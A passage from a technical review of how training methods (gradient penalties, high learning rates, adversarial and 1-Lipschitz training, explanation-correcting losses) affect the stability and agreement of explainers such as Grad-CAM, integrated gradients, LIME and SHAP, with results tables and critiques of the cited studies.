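Only the gradient penalty directly targets an explainer. For small input changes, it is also close to IG-NORM, the loss of Chen and colleagues.

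Their sensitivity score scales both maps to length 1 and measures the distance between them after the attack. It equals twice the sine of half the angle between the maps, so 0 means no change in direction and 2 means a complete reversal. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Training | Accuracy | Input gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
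| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Sharpness-aware | 79% | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Softplus after training | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The gradient penalty lowered Grad-CAM's sensitivity by 59% and the input gradient's by 82%. Across the seven rows, the input gradient's sensitivity correlates at 0.93 with that of Grad-CAM but only at about 0.6 with that of integrated gradients. On this network, then, Grad-CAM followed the input gradient more closely than integrated gradients did, although the theory gives less reason to expect Grad-CAM to follow it. Mehrpanah and colleagues also report that the sensitivities of different explainers are highly correlated.

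The same penalty did worse on their other networks. Each cell gives the sensitivity with ordinary training and then with the gradient penalty:

| Network and data | Input gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Imagenette | 0.61 → 0.11 | 0.22 → 0.09 |
| ViT-B/16, Imagenette | 0.11 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| ResNet-34, STL-10 | 0.27 → 0.20 | 0.09 → 0.12 |
| ViT-Tiny, STL-10 | 0.69 → 0.65 | 0.38 → 0.39 |
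| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.27 → 0.55 |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 0.29 → 0.22 | 0.28 → 0.19 |

The penalty stabilised the input gradient on five of the six networks but Grad-CAM on only two. For one of those two, ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10, the penalised network also used a learning rate 50 times lower than the ordinary network's, so the penalty may not explain the gain. On ResNet-18, the penalty made both the input gradient and Grad-CAM much less stable, which can happen because it shrinks the gradient without controlling its direction.

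Methods that don't target an explainer were more reliable on the convolutional networks. A high learning rate lowered Grad-CAM's sensitivity from 0.09 to 0.07 on ResNet-34 and from 0.27 to 0.08 on ResNet-18. Adversarial training lowered it to 0.04 on ResNet-34 and 0.07 on ResNet-18. On ViT-Tiny with STL-10, however, the high learning rate raised Grad-CAM's sensitivity from 0.38 to 0.53. STL-10 has few labelled images, and the transformers did not converge reliably on it.

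### How far to trust these scores

Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the log-probability of the predicted class instead of its score. This gives ReLU networks non-zero second derivatives, so the attack doesn't need a softplus substitute. But it also means that Grad-CAM's channel weights are no longer constant. They become proportional to

$$w^c_k-\sum_j p_j\,w^j_k$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. Suppose a network gives class A a probability of 99% and class B the remaining 1%. The weights are then proportional to $w^A_k-w^B_k$. If an attack moves the 1% from B to class C, they become proportional to $w^A_k-w^C_k$, although the prediction and its confidence haven't changed. The input gradient has the same problem, because it changes from the gradient of $f_A-f_B$ to that of $f_A-f_C$. Some of the correlation between the two explainers may therefore come from the choice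 of output, and it might be weaker for class scores.

The attack was also mild, moving standardised images by at most 1 unit in Euclidean distance and taking only ten steps. If the standard deviation of pixel values is a quarter of their range, that distance is about 0.25 when pixels are scaled from 0 to 1. On the same scale, an 8/255 attack moves a photograph by 12. On the ordinary ResNet-50, random changes altered the integrated-gradients map by 0.20, twice as much as the attack did. The worst change of a given size must alter the map at least as much as the average change of that size, so either the random changes were larger than the attack's or the attack missed much of the instability.

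Random changes also reverse one of the main results. They moved Grad-CAM by 0.01 on the ordinary ResNet-50, but by 0.05 on the network with the high learning rate.

The last row of the ResNet-50 table shows why stability scores need an accuracy figure beside them. The researchers replaced ReLU with softplus at $\beta=1$ after training. Softplus output exceeds ReLU's by up to 0.69, at an input of zero, and these differences can build up over 50 layers. The network's accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, while all six explainers scored a perfect 0.00. Random changes still moved its input gradient by 0.13, so the attack probably missed some instability here too. But even a true zero would be worthless, since a network could achieve it by giving every image the same map. Training with softplus from the start gave a Grad-CAM score of 0.05 at 75% accuracy, which is much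 better evidence of a useful, stable network.

### Why the learning rate might matter

The high learning rate is attractive because it adds no computation, while the gradient penalty makes training about four times slower. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature $h$ in one weight, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta h$. If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the distance grows and training leaves that minimum. Training with a high learning rate can therefore settle only where the loss is fairly flat in the weights. For ResNet-50, Mehrpanah and colleagues raised the rate from 0.005 to 0.5, which lowers this limit on curvature from 400 to 4.

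The second step connects the weights to the input. The first layer multiplies the image by a weight matrix $W$, so a small change to $W$ can have the same effect on later layers as a small change to $x$. If the output is $z=g(Wx)$, then

$$\|\nabla_xz\|\le\frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_Wz\|$$

A network whose output is insensitive to its weights is therefore insensitive to its input, unless $W$ is large compared with $x$. Applying this to every layer gives a limit on input curvature of about $2/(c\eta)$, where $c$ depends on the sizes of the weights and activations. Their Proposition 1 states that a higher learning rate should lower input curvature, at least on average and close to convergence.

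The proof does not establish this. It approximates the Hessian with products of first derivatives, much as Wang and colleagues' penalty does, so it bounds the length of the gradient rather than how fast the gradient changes direction. It also compares upper bounds on the curvatures rather than the curvatures themselves. Suppose $c=1$ and the learning rate rises from 0.01 to 0.1. The bound falls from 200 to 20, but the actual curvature could still rise from 10 to 15. The gap between them would then shrink from 190 to 5, consistent with the proof's assumption that such gaps shrink at higher learning rates.

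The case for high learning rates therefore depends on the experiments, which used a low baseline rate. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose 0.005 so that every method could train without diverging. The rate of 0.5 also gave higher accuracy. An analyst whose network trained at a more usual rate, such as 0.1, may already have some of the benefit.

### Adversarial training under a stronger attack

Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, tested Grad-CAM under much stronger attacks. They attacked ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10 for 500 steps, allowing changes of up to 8/255, and tuned the attack settings separately for each trained network. In a preliminary test, attacks on the explanation needed at least 200 steps to converge, 20 times as many as Mehrpanah and colleagues used for Grad-CAM.

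One experiment compared three forms of adversarial training (PGD-AT, TRADES and MART) with versions that add a penalty on changes in the Grad-CAM map. It also included IG-NORM, but modified to compare Grad-CAM maps instead of using integrated gradients. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether training on integrated gradients stabilises Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM was the only explainer tested.

The table gives the average Pearson correlation between Grad-CAM maps before and after an attack that changes the explanation and keeps the prediction. The versions with a Grad-CAM penalty trained against the same kind of attack:

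| Training | Accuracy | Correlation under attack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9% | −0.47 | not reported |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.86 | 91 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.86 | 96 |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.89 | 95 |
| PGD-AT with Grad-CAM penalty | 75.9% | −0.45 | 607 |
| TRADES with Grad-CAM penalty | 85.3% | 0.80 | 589 |
| MART with Grad-CAM penalty | 83.6% | 0.52 | 606 |
| IG-NORM rewritten for Grad-CAM | 81.5% | −0.40 | 612 |

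Plain adversarial training, with no explanation term, protected Grad-CAM better than any of the versions designed to do so, with about a sixth of the computation. The maps of unattacked images still had an average correlation of 0.71 to 0.78 with those of the original networks, so the protection did not come from making every map alike. However, adversarial training reduced accuracy by 12 to 17 percentage points. TRADES with a Grad-CAM penalty was somewhat less stable than plain TRADES but about 5 points more accurate, so an analyst could reasonably prefer it.

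The choice of training attack explains much of the difference. When Hahnemann and colleagues trained PGD-AT with the Grad-CAM penalty against attacks on both the prediction and the explanation, the mean squared change in the map under the same test fell from 0.303 to 0.039. The ordinary network scored 0.329 and plain PGD-AT scored 0.021. Most of the stability therefore seems to come from resistance to attacks on the prediction. Some of the poor results may also come from tuning, since they found no satisfactory settings for several methods when the training attacks did not target the prediction.

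Hahnemann and colleagues say the reasons remain unclear. Keeping ten class scores steady places only ten constraints on the 4,096 values in ResNet20's last feature maps, so changes in different cells could still cancel, as in the two-cell example. The stable maps suggest that adversarial training rarely leaves large cancelling changes. These maps and the earlier results for gradient-based explainers are good evidence that adversarial training steadies the network's internal features as well as its output.

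Both experiments used everyday photographs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues attacked ten explainers, including the Grad-CAM variant Grad-CAM++, on three medical datasets. They found that explanations were often unstable even under changes too small to see. But they compared explainers rather than training methods, so it is unclear whether adversarial training would help as much on medical images.

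### Attention maps often become less stable

Mehrpanah and colleagues also attacked five attention-based explainers on their transformers, including the last layer's raw attention and attention rollout. These attacks took 50 larger steps, so the scores aren't comparable with those for Grad-CAM. The sensitivities for rollout were:

| Training | Imagenette | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
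| Gradient penalty | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| High learning rate | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Adversarial | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The gradient penalty and the high learning rate made rollout less stable on all three datasets, although both stabilised the input gradient on the same networks. Rollout lost much more stability on Imagenette than on the other two datasets, where the effect was small. An analyst who chose the Imagenette transformer trained with the gradient penalty for its stable gradients, and then explained it with rollout, would get less stable maps than from an ordinary network. Adversarial training stabilised rollout every time, but less than it stabilised Grad-CAM in ResNet20.

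Besides the fact that $f$ does not determine the attention weights, Mehrpanah and colleagues propose a more specific reason for the failure, based on the weights' entropy. In a standard transformer, the softmax function makes each position's attention weights $a_i$ positive and scales them to add up to 1. Their entropy, $-\sum_i a_i\ln a_i$, measures how evenly they are spread. With 196 image patches, it ranges from 0, when one patch has all the weight, to $\ln196\approx5.28$, when every patch has the same weight. A high learning rate tends to lead to larger values in the matrices that produce the weights. Attention can then become more concentrated, and an attack can shift it more.

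Their Proposition 2 states that attention becomes less sensitive as its minimum entropy rises. With two positions and no lower limit on entropy, the weights can move from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, a distance of 1.41. If the entropy must be at least 0.5, they can move only from about $(0.2,0.8)$ to $(0.8,0.2)$, a distance of 0.85. This comparison assumes an attacker can produce any weights the limit allows. A real attacker can make only small changes to the image, so 0.85 is an upper limit. A layer that always gives $(0.2,0.8)$ has low entropy but is perfectly stable. The proposition therefore shows how unstable attention could become, but does not show that lower entropy makes it less stable.

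The experiments only partly support the entropy explanation. On Imagenette, the gradient penalty and the high learning rate lowered average entropy from 5.26 to about 5.02, and rollout became less stable. But on CIFAR-10, the high learning rate lowered the sensitivity of raw attention from 0.91 to 0.00 while average entropy changed only in the fifth decimal place. On STL-10, sharpness-aware training raised rollout's sensitivity from 0.41 to 0.76 with no visible change in entropy.

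Average entropy is also a poor test of the proposition, because the proposition concerns the lowest entropy an attack can reach. The ordinary CIFAR-10 transformer spread its attention almost evenly, but its sensitivity of 0.91 means the attack typically turned the raw attention map by about 54 degrees. Two nearly even maps can't be that far apart, so the attacked maps must have been much more concentrated.

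Attention spread evenly over every patch has high entropy and is stable, but an analyst learns nothing from it, so high entropy is not a good goal in itself. The adversarially trained Imagenette transformer had an average entropy of 5.27, close to the maximum, so part of its small gain in stability may come from evenly spread attention.

To test whether normalisation was the obstacle, Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the softmax. They applied a smooth activation function, GELU, to the two matrices that produce the attention scores and multiplied the results, so the scores no longer had to add up to 1. On Imagenette, a high learning rate then reduced sensitivity from 0.47 to 0.33 for raw attention and from 0.29 to 0.17 for rollout. But raw attention's sensitivity was still more than twice the 0.14 measured in the ordinary softmax network. Sensitivity also rose from 0.73 to 1.01 for an explainer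 that combines attention with gradients, and on STL-10 it rose from 0.12 to 0.61 for rollout.

Without softmax, the gradient penalty raised rollout's sensitivity from 0.29 to 0.85 on Imagenette but lowered it from 0.85 to 0.43 on CIFAR-10. Removing softmax helped only with GELU, not with softplus or the other activation functions Mehrpanah and colleagues tried, which suggests that normalisation isn't the only obstacle. They describe unnormalised attention as necessary but not sufficient for these gains. It isn't necessary for stabilising attention maps in general, because adversarial training made rollout steadier on all three datasets with softmax in place.

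## Experiments on LIME, SHAP and agreement between explainers

At the start of 2023, the SHAP Python package had over 6 million downloads in 30 days and the LIME package had over 350,000 (*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023). The most important experiment for people who use these packages would train a network for stable integrated gradients or input gradients, then attack the network's LIME or SHAP explanations directly. A short search of the literature found no such experiment, so the evidence on transfer to LIME and SHAP is indirect.

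The closest results by name are those for ART with GradSHAP, but GradSHAP uses gradients and is not a substitute for SHAP itself. Broad comparisons of explainers also leave the effect of stability training on LIME and SHAP untested. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated eight explainers, including SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but neither LIME nor SHAP, and none of its networks had stability training.

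The amount of computation is probably one reason. With 10,000 masks per map and 200 attack steps, a SHAP attack on a single photograph takes 2 million evaluations of the network, plus the derivatives. For fixed masks, each score is a weighted sum of outputs, which an attacker can differentiate, so the attack is still feasible in principle. For tabular data with seven features, exact SHAP with a fixed baseline needs only 128 network outputs.

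### Training for better linear explanations

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, trained networks with LIME in mind. Their method, ExpO, penalises a network wherever a linear model describes it badly. For each training input, it draws $m$ noisy copies $x'_j$, fits a linear model with coefficients $\beta$ to the outputs, and adds the remaining error to the loss:

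$$\min_\beta\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\big(f(x'_j)-\beta\cdot x'_j\big)^2$$

This is nearly the same regression that LIME fits, so LIME is close to being the explainer used in training. MAPLE is closer to a held-out explainer. It also fits a linear model, but it uses an ensemble of decision trees to choose the neighbouring points.

A good linear fit also makes the explanation more stable. Suppose a single linear function fits the noisy copies of both $x$ and $x+d$ with a root-mean-square error of at most $e$, where the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. With many copies, a least-squares fit around either input has coefficients within $e/\sigma$ of that function's, so the two explanations differ by at most $2e/\sigma$. For $e=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.5$, this bound is 0.2.

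The experiments used small tables of numbers, such as 506 house prices with 11 features each. Plumb and colleagues added noise of 0.1 standard deviations to each test input and measured the average squared change in the explanation. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training and then for ExpO, averaged over 20 runs:

| Dataset | LIME | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | 0.0011 → 0.0001 | 0.0150 → 0.0017 |
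| Communities | 0.022 → 0.005 | 1.2 → 0.8 |
| Housing | 0.0047 → 0.0012 | 0.18 → 0.10 |
| Music | 0.0110 → 0.0023 | 0.08 → 0.05 |
| Red wine | 0.00130 → 0.00007 | 0.0043 → 0.0009 |

The squared change fell by 74 to 95% for LIME and by 33 to 89% for MAPLE, with little effect on prediction error. On a sixth dataset, which was almost exactly linear, MAPLE's changes were negligible with either kind of training. Stability therefore partly transferred from one explainer that fits linear models to another.

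A variant of ExpO that needs less computation penalises the error along one randomly chosen feature at a time. On four of the five datasets in the table, it gave more stable MAPLE explanations than the full penalty did, but less stable LIME explanations. The differences for MAPLE are small compared with the variation between runs, but they suggest that some of the improvement in LIME's stability was specific to LIME.

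Smaller coefficients would also reduce the absolute change, but they don't seem to be the main cause, at least in the one housing example that Plumb and colleagues print. In that example, the LIME explanation has a length of about 0.71 for the ordinary network and 0.66 for one trained with the variant that needs less computation.

None of this shows that training on gradients would stabilise LIME. Plumb and colleagues argue that a gradient is a poor substitute for a local fit because it depends only on the function at $x$ and can't be adjusted to a wider neighbourhood. The two can differ greatly, as they do for the rippled line $x+0.01\sin(1000x)$. A linear fit with noise of 0.5 leaves an average squared error of only 0.00005, so ExpO would hardly penalise the ripples, although the input gradient varies between −9 and 11.

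The gains seem useful in practice. In a study with 54 participants, people using explanations to raise a predicted house price to a target needed an average of 8.0 steps with the ExpO network and 11.5 with the ordinary one. However, the stability tests used only random changes to the inputs, and Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that ExpO does not address attacks on explanations.

### Training two explainers to agree

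Schwarzschild and colleagues did train on gradients, and they measured what happened to LIME and SHAP. Their target was agreement: two explainers often rank the features of the same input differently, which leaves an analyst unsure which to believe. Their loss rewards a network when its input gradient resembles its integrated gradients:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\ell-\lambda\big(\mu s+(1-\mu)p\big)$$

Here $s$ is the Spearman correlation between the two maps, $p$ is their Pearson correlation, $\lambda$ sets the weight on agreement, and $\mu$ divides that weight between the two correlations. The published formula has a plus sign before the second $\lambda$, which would reward disagreement, so a minus sign must be intended. Ranks have no useful derivative, so training uses a smooth approximation to them.

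They trained networks with three hidden layers on three tabular datasets (Bank Marketing, California Housing and Electricity), each with two classes and six or seven features. They then compared six explainers on unseen data, with $\lambda=0.5$ and $\mu=0.75$. Their main measure, pairwise rank agreement, is the share of feature pairs that two explainers put in the same order. Two random rankings would score 50%.

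On California Housing, agreement between the input gradient and integrated gradients rose from 87% to 96%. Neither SmoothGrad nor LIME was in the loss, but agreement between them rose from 56%, little better than chance, to 79%. Schwarzschild and colleagues report gains for every pair of explainers they tested, including pairs with SHAP, though they call some of the results modest.

The increased agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME does not show that LIME's ranking changed, because SmoothGrad's could have moved towards it. The agreement between LIME and SHAP is better evidence, because neither method uses gradients and their agreement rose on all three datasets as $\lambda$ increased. A loss based only on gradients must therefore have changed the network's outputs on the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP use. With so few features, those inputs are probably much closer to ordinary data than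 a photograph with half its pixels greyed out, so the effect may be weaker for images.

Greater agreement came at some cost in accuracy. These figures are for $\mu=0.75$:

| Dataset | Linear model | Network, $\lambda=0$ | Network, $\lambda=0.5$ | Network, $\lambda=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
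| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 79.0% |

A linear model is the natural comparison, because an analyst willing to give up much accuracy could use one and read the coefficients directly. On California Housing, training with the agreement loss at $\lambda=0.5$ halved the network's accuracy advantage over the linear model. With the Pearson term alone, the network's accuracy on the same dataset fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's.

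Schwarzschild and colleagues expected the agreement loss to make the network more linear, since the easiest way to make the gradient at $x$ match the average gradient along a path is to keep it constant along the path. To test this, they picked random planes through three data points, fitted a linear model to the network's outputs on each plane, and recorded the average error. On Electricity, the error fell as $\lambda$ rose. It fell by a similar amount in networks with more weight decay and no agreement loss, but those networks showed almost no gain in agreement. They conclude that linearity alone is not enough to improve agreement.

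That conclusion is weaker than it seems, because the error is in the units of the network's output. Dividing every output by ten would cut the error to a tenth without making the function any straighter, and weight decay tends to shrink outputs. The weight-decay networks may therefore have had smaller outputs rather than more linear functions. This doubt applies less to the agreement loss, because plots of the networks trained with it also show straighter contours, and contours keep their shape when the outputs shrink. Dividing the error by the spread of the outputs would give a fairer comparison.

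Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked whether the explanations had become less informative. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often an explainer ranked at least one random feature in its top five. For LIME on Electricity, the rate fell from 11.8% of inputs to 9.1%. For SHAP, it fell on two datasets but rose on California Housing, from 8.7% to 20.4%. The explanations did not generally get worse, but an analyst using SHAP on California Housing would be misled more often.

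### Agreement at one input and stability across inputs

Agreement is how similar two explainers' attributions are on the same input, while stability is how similar one explainer's attributions are on two nearby inputs. A network can have either property without the other.

The earlier example $\min(x_1,x_2)$ shows that explainers can agree without being stable. The two explainers in the loss, the input gradient and integrated gradients, agree exactly at each input, but both flip from $(1,0)$ at $(1,1.01)$ to $(0,1)$ at $(1.01,1)$. The same problem affects any ReLU network without bias terms. Scaling such a network's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input and equals its average there. In their argument, Schwarzschild and colleagues treat integrated gradients as this average, without the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$.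 On that definition, the network gets the best possible agreement score however sharply its gradient changes between neighbouring lines through zero.

Explanations can be stable without agreeing. For the function $2x_1+x_2$ at $(1,3)$, the input gradient is $(2,1)$ and the SHAP explanation is $(2,3)$, so they rank the features in opposite orders. Moving to $(1.01,3)$ leaves the gradient unchanged and changes the SHAP explanation only to $(2.02,3)$. Weight decay may be a practical example. Lin and colleagues found that it made SHAP and LIME explanations more stable, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found that it hardly improved agreement, but the two studies used different datasets and decay strengths.

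The two properties are still connected. If a held-out explainer $E$ agrees with a trained explainer $T$ at both inputs, and $T$ is stable, then $E$ can't change much either. For any distance $D$ that obeys the triangle inequality,

$$D\big(E(x),E(\tilde x)\big)\le D\big(E(x),T(x)\big)+D\big(T(x),T(\tilde x)\big)+D\big(T(\tilde x),E(\tilde x)\big)$$

The share of feature pairs that two rankings order differently is such a distance. On the ordinary California Housing network, LIME and SmoothGrad agree on 56% of pairs on average. If they agree at that rate at each of two inputs, and SmoothGrad's ranking is the same at both, LIME's two rankings could still differ on up to 88% of pairs. With 79% agreement, the limit would be 42%. The agreement loss could therefore help stability transfer to LIME, but only if SmoothGrad is stable on the trained network. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not measure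 the stability of any explainer.

### LIME on adversarially trained classifiers

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared explanations for ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They used 1,735 photographs that all four networks classify correctly. Adversarial training lowered overall accuracy from 69% to 51% for GoogLeNet and from 76% to 56% for ResNet-50.

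When Bansal and colleagues added random noise to a photograph, the average rank correlation between the input gradients before and after was about 36 times as high for the adversarially trained networks as for the ordinary ones. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary networks' average must have been below 0.03.

For the other explainers, they kept the photograph fixed and changed a setting of the explainer. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) treats robustness to settings as separate from robustness to changes in the input, so these results do not measure stability in the usual sense. The scores use structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images region by region and equals 1 if they are identical. Each cell gives the score for ordinary and then for adversarial training:

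| Explainer | Setting changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Number of noisy copies | 0.64 → 0.96 | 0.79 → 0.98 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Random seed | 0.74 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.95 |
| LIME | Random seed | 0.59 → 0.71 | 0.56 → 0.67 |
| Sliding patch | Patch size | 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.82 → 0.69 |

LIME improved on this measure, but Bansal and colleagues found no consistent gain across their three measures, which also included rank correlation. Raising the number of patches from 50 to 150 made no significant difference. The sliding-patch method, which covers one square of the image at a time and records the drop in class probability, became less consistent on ResNet-50.

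Meaningful Perturbation also hides parts of the picture, but it uses gradient descent to find the smallest region to blur that removes the prediction. Its large gain suggests that adversarial training helps explainers that use the network's gradients, even if they also alter large parts of the image.

Variation in LIME's explanations between random seeds still gives some information about the function, because this sampling noise would disappear if the output were exactly a sum of separate contributions from each patch. The weak result for LIME therefore suggests that adversarial training did not bring the networks much closer to such a sum.

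Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the training, which made the networks robust to changes in individual pixels but not in whole patches. The distances support their explanation. They trained GoogLeNet on changes of up to 3 units in Euclidean length, whereas greying half of a photograph moves it about 69 units by the earlier estimate. The noise in their gradient test was also large, at about 39 units, but it was spread over 150,000 directions, so it moved the image only about 0.1 units along any one direction chosen in advance. A mask moves the image the full 69 units along one direction. A network can therefore be smooth under heavy random noise and still respond irregularly to hidden patches.

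### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A 1-Lipschitz network is designed so that its output never changes by more than the distance the input moves. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) studied such networks in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*. They constrained every layer and used a loss from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another over the smallest total distance. The loss pushes the two classes' average outputs apart and penalises examples too close to the decision boundary.

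They measured stability as one minus the Spearman correlation between the maps for nearby images, so lower is better. Each cell gives the score for an ordinary network and then for a 1-Lipschitz one:

| Dataset | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.91 → 0.59 | 0.82 → 0.55 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.77 → 0.51 | 0.95 → 0.52 | 0.87 → 0.52 |
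| Cats and dogs | 0.69 → 0.58 | 0.82 → 0.64 | 0.76 → 0.61 |
| ImageNet | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.82 → 0.62 | 0.74 → 0.60 |

All three explainers became steadier on all four datasets, although the training loss included none of them. The rankings were still far from stable, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.49. Serrurier and colleagues also mention a 2022 study in which Fel and colleagues reported better explanation scores for 1-Lipschitz networks, but only on metrics they proposed in that study.

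The input gradient and SmoothGrad maps also became more alike, with the distance between them falling from 0.070 to 0.0075 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.14 to 0.0003 on CelebA. Serrurier and colleagues conclude that averaging over noisy copies is unnecessary for these networks. But on the two datasets of larger photographs, the distance fell by only 10 to 14%. Unless the maps are rescaled first, the distance also depends on their magnitude, and a 1-Lipschitz network can't have a gradient with a norm above 1. Smaller gradients may therefore account for some of the large falls.

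Limiting how fast the output changes does not by itself keep the gradient steady, as the rippled line shows. The loss may explain more of the gain. Serrurier and colleagues prove that, for an ideal solution with well-separated classes, moving a distance $|f(x)|$ in a straight line along the gradient, towards the other class, brings the output exactly to zero. A 1-Lipschitz function can change that much over that distance only by changing at the maximum rate the whole way, so its gradient must stay constant along the line. The proof doesn't cover changes in other directions, and a trained network only approximates the ideal solution. The two kinds of network also used different activation functions, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the Lipschitz constraint.

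In theory, a 1-Lipschitz network should help SHAP more directly than it helps the gradient-based explainers. The bound of $2L\|d\|$ on the change in a SHAP score is small only if the Lipschitz constant is small at the masked copies, and a 1-Lipschitz network has a small constant everywhere. With a fixed baseline, an input change of length 0.1 can change each score by at most 0.2. For an 8/255 attack on a photograph, the limit is about 24, so the guarantee is useful only if the important scores are larger than that. Serrurier and colleagues did not include LIME or SHAP in their stability tests, so whether these networks have more stable SHAP explanations in practice is untested.

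## Evidence from training that corrects explanations

Researchers who study stability training mostly check one explainer against another. If a held-out explainer becomes steadier, the function probably became smoother, but only the explainers support that conclusion. Training that corrects explanations can be checked without an explainer. It targets a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, such as a coloured patch that appears only beside harmless skin lesions. The loss pushes one explainer's scores for the patch towards zero, and researchers then test the network on images where the patch no longer predicts the label. If accuracy recovers, the network has stopped relying on the patch, but if accuracy stays low even though the trained explainer gives the patch a score of zero, training has only masked the reliance.

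### Penalising the input gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, mark the features that should not matter in each training image $x_n$ with a mask $A_n$ of ones and zeros. They then add this penalty to the classification loss:

$$\lambda\sum_n\sum_i\Big(A_{ni}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ni}}\sum_k\log p_k(x_n)\Big)^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. With two classes, the inner sum is $\log p+\log(1-p)$, and its derivative is $1-2p$ times the derivative of the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The penalty therefore vanishes when $p=\frac{1}{2}$ and is strongest when $p$ is near 0 or 1. A network that predicts the label from a patch produces probabilities near 0 or 1 on its training images, so the penalty is strong on the images where it needs to correct the network.

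The main test uses Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey 4-by-4 square in a random corner. In the training images, the shade of the square is $255-25y$ for digit $y$, so the shade alone identifies the digit. In the test images, the shade is random. A small network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. The same design reached 96% on ordinary digits, and with the penalty on the squares, test accuracy on Decoy MNIST rose to that level.

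A low penalty alone would not have shown this. The training squares have only ten shades, from 30 to 255. Suppose the network's output is a smoothed step function of the shade, flat around each of these ten values and steep halfway between them. The gradient at the square is then zero on every training image, even though the network can still predict every label from the shade. Such a network would be right about one time in ten on the test images, so the recovered accuracy rules out this form of masking.

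Ross and colleagues also built tiny colour images that a network can classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Networks trained normally always learned the corner rule. With a penalty on the corners, the large gradients moved to the top row. Both rules are perfectly accurate, so accuracy on a large dataset can't show whether the network switched rules. Accuracy on small datasets gives some evidence that it did, because the penalised network needed more examples, as expected if it had lost the easier rule.

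These experiments compare LIME with the input gradient only on networks trained without the penalty, so they don't test whether the penalty also corrects explanations from an attribution method not used in training.

### What held-out explainers give to the forbidden region

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, ran that test. They compared six correction methods on Decoy MNIST and on a version with pictures of clothing:

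- RRR is the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.
- RRR-G applies the same idea to Grad-CAM.
- RBR penalises the product of the input gradient and an influence function, which estimates how changing a training image would alter the network's weights.
- CDEP penalises contextual decomposition, an explainer that splits each layer's output into a part due to a marked region and a part due to everything else.
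- HINT rewards Grad-CAM for highlighting the digit or garment, with no penalty on the square.
- CE adds copies of the training images with random values in place of the square. Its loss contains no explainer.

For each explainer, Friedrich and colleagues set negative scores to zero, rescale the map from 0 to 1, and report the share of the square's pixels that score above a threshold, such as the average pixel score over the test set. The table gives this share as a percentage, first for digits and then for clothing, averaged over five runs. Bold marks an explainer that the loss uses. Their abbreviation IG stands for input gradient, not integrated gradients, which they did not test.

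| Training | Test accuracy | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9 / 58.3 | 23.1 / 25.0 | 38.7 / 34.8 | 59.8 / 57.6 |
| RRR | 98.8 / 89.4 | **0.0 / 0.0** | 13.3 / 24.2 | 32.1 / 27.4 |
| RRR-G | 97.4 / 78.6 | 11.9 / 2.1 | **1.5 / 4.6** | 33.3 / 38.1 |
| RBR | 99.1 / 87.6 | **2.0 / 6.0** | 15.2 / 16.0 | 37.7 / 34.9 |
| CDEP | 97.1 / 76.7 | 15.0 / 15.9 | 27.8 / 39.1 | 37.9 / 40.2 |
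| HINT | 96.6 / 58.2 | 11.9 / 29.4 | **46.8 / 27.8** | 53.8 / 51.4 |
| CE | 98.9 / 87.7 | 7.3 / 8.1 | 14.7 / 24.4 | 36.9 / 31.1 |

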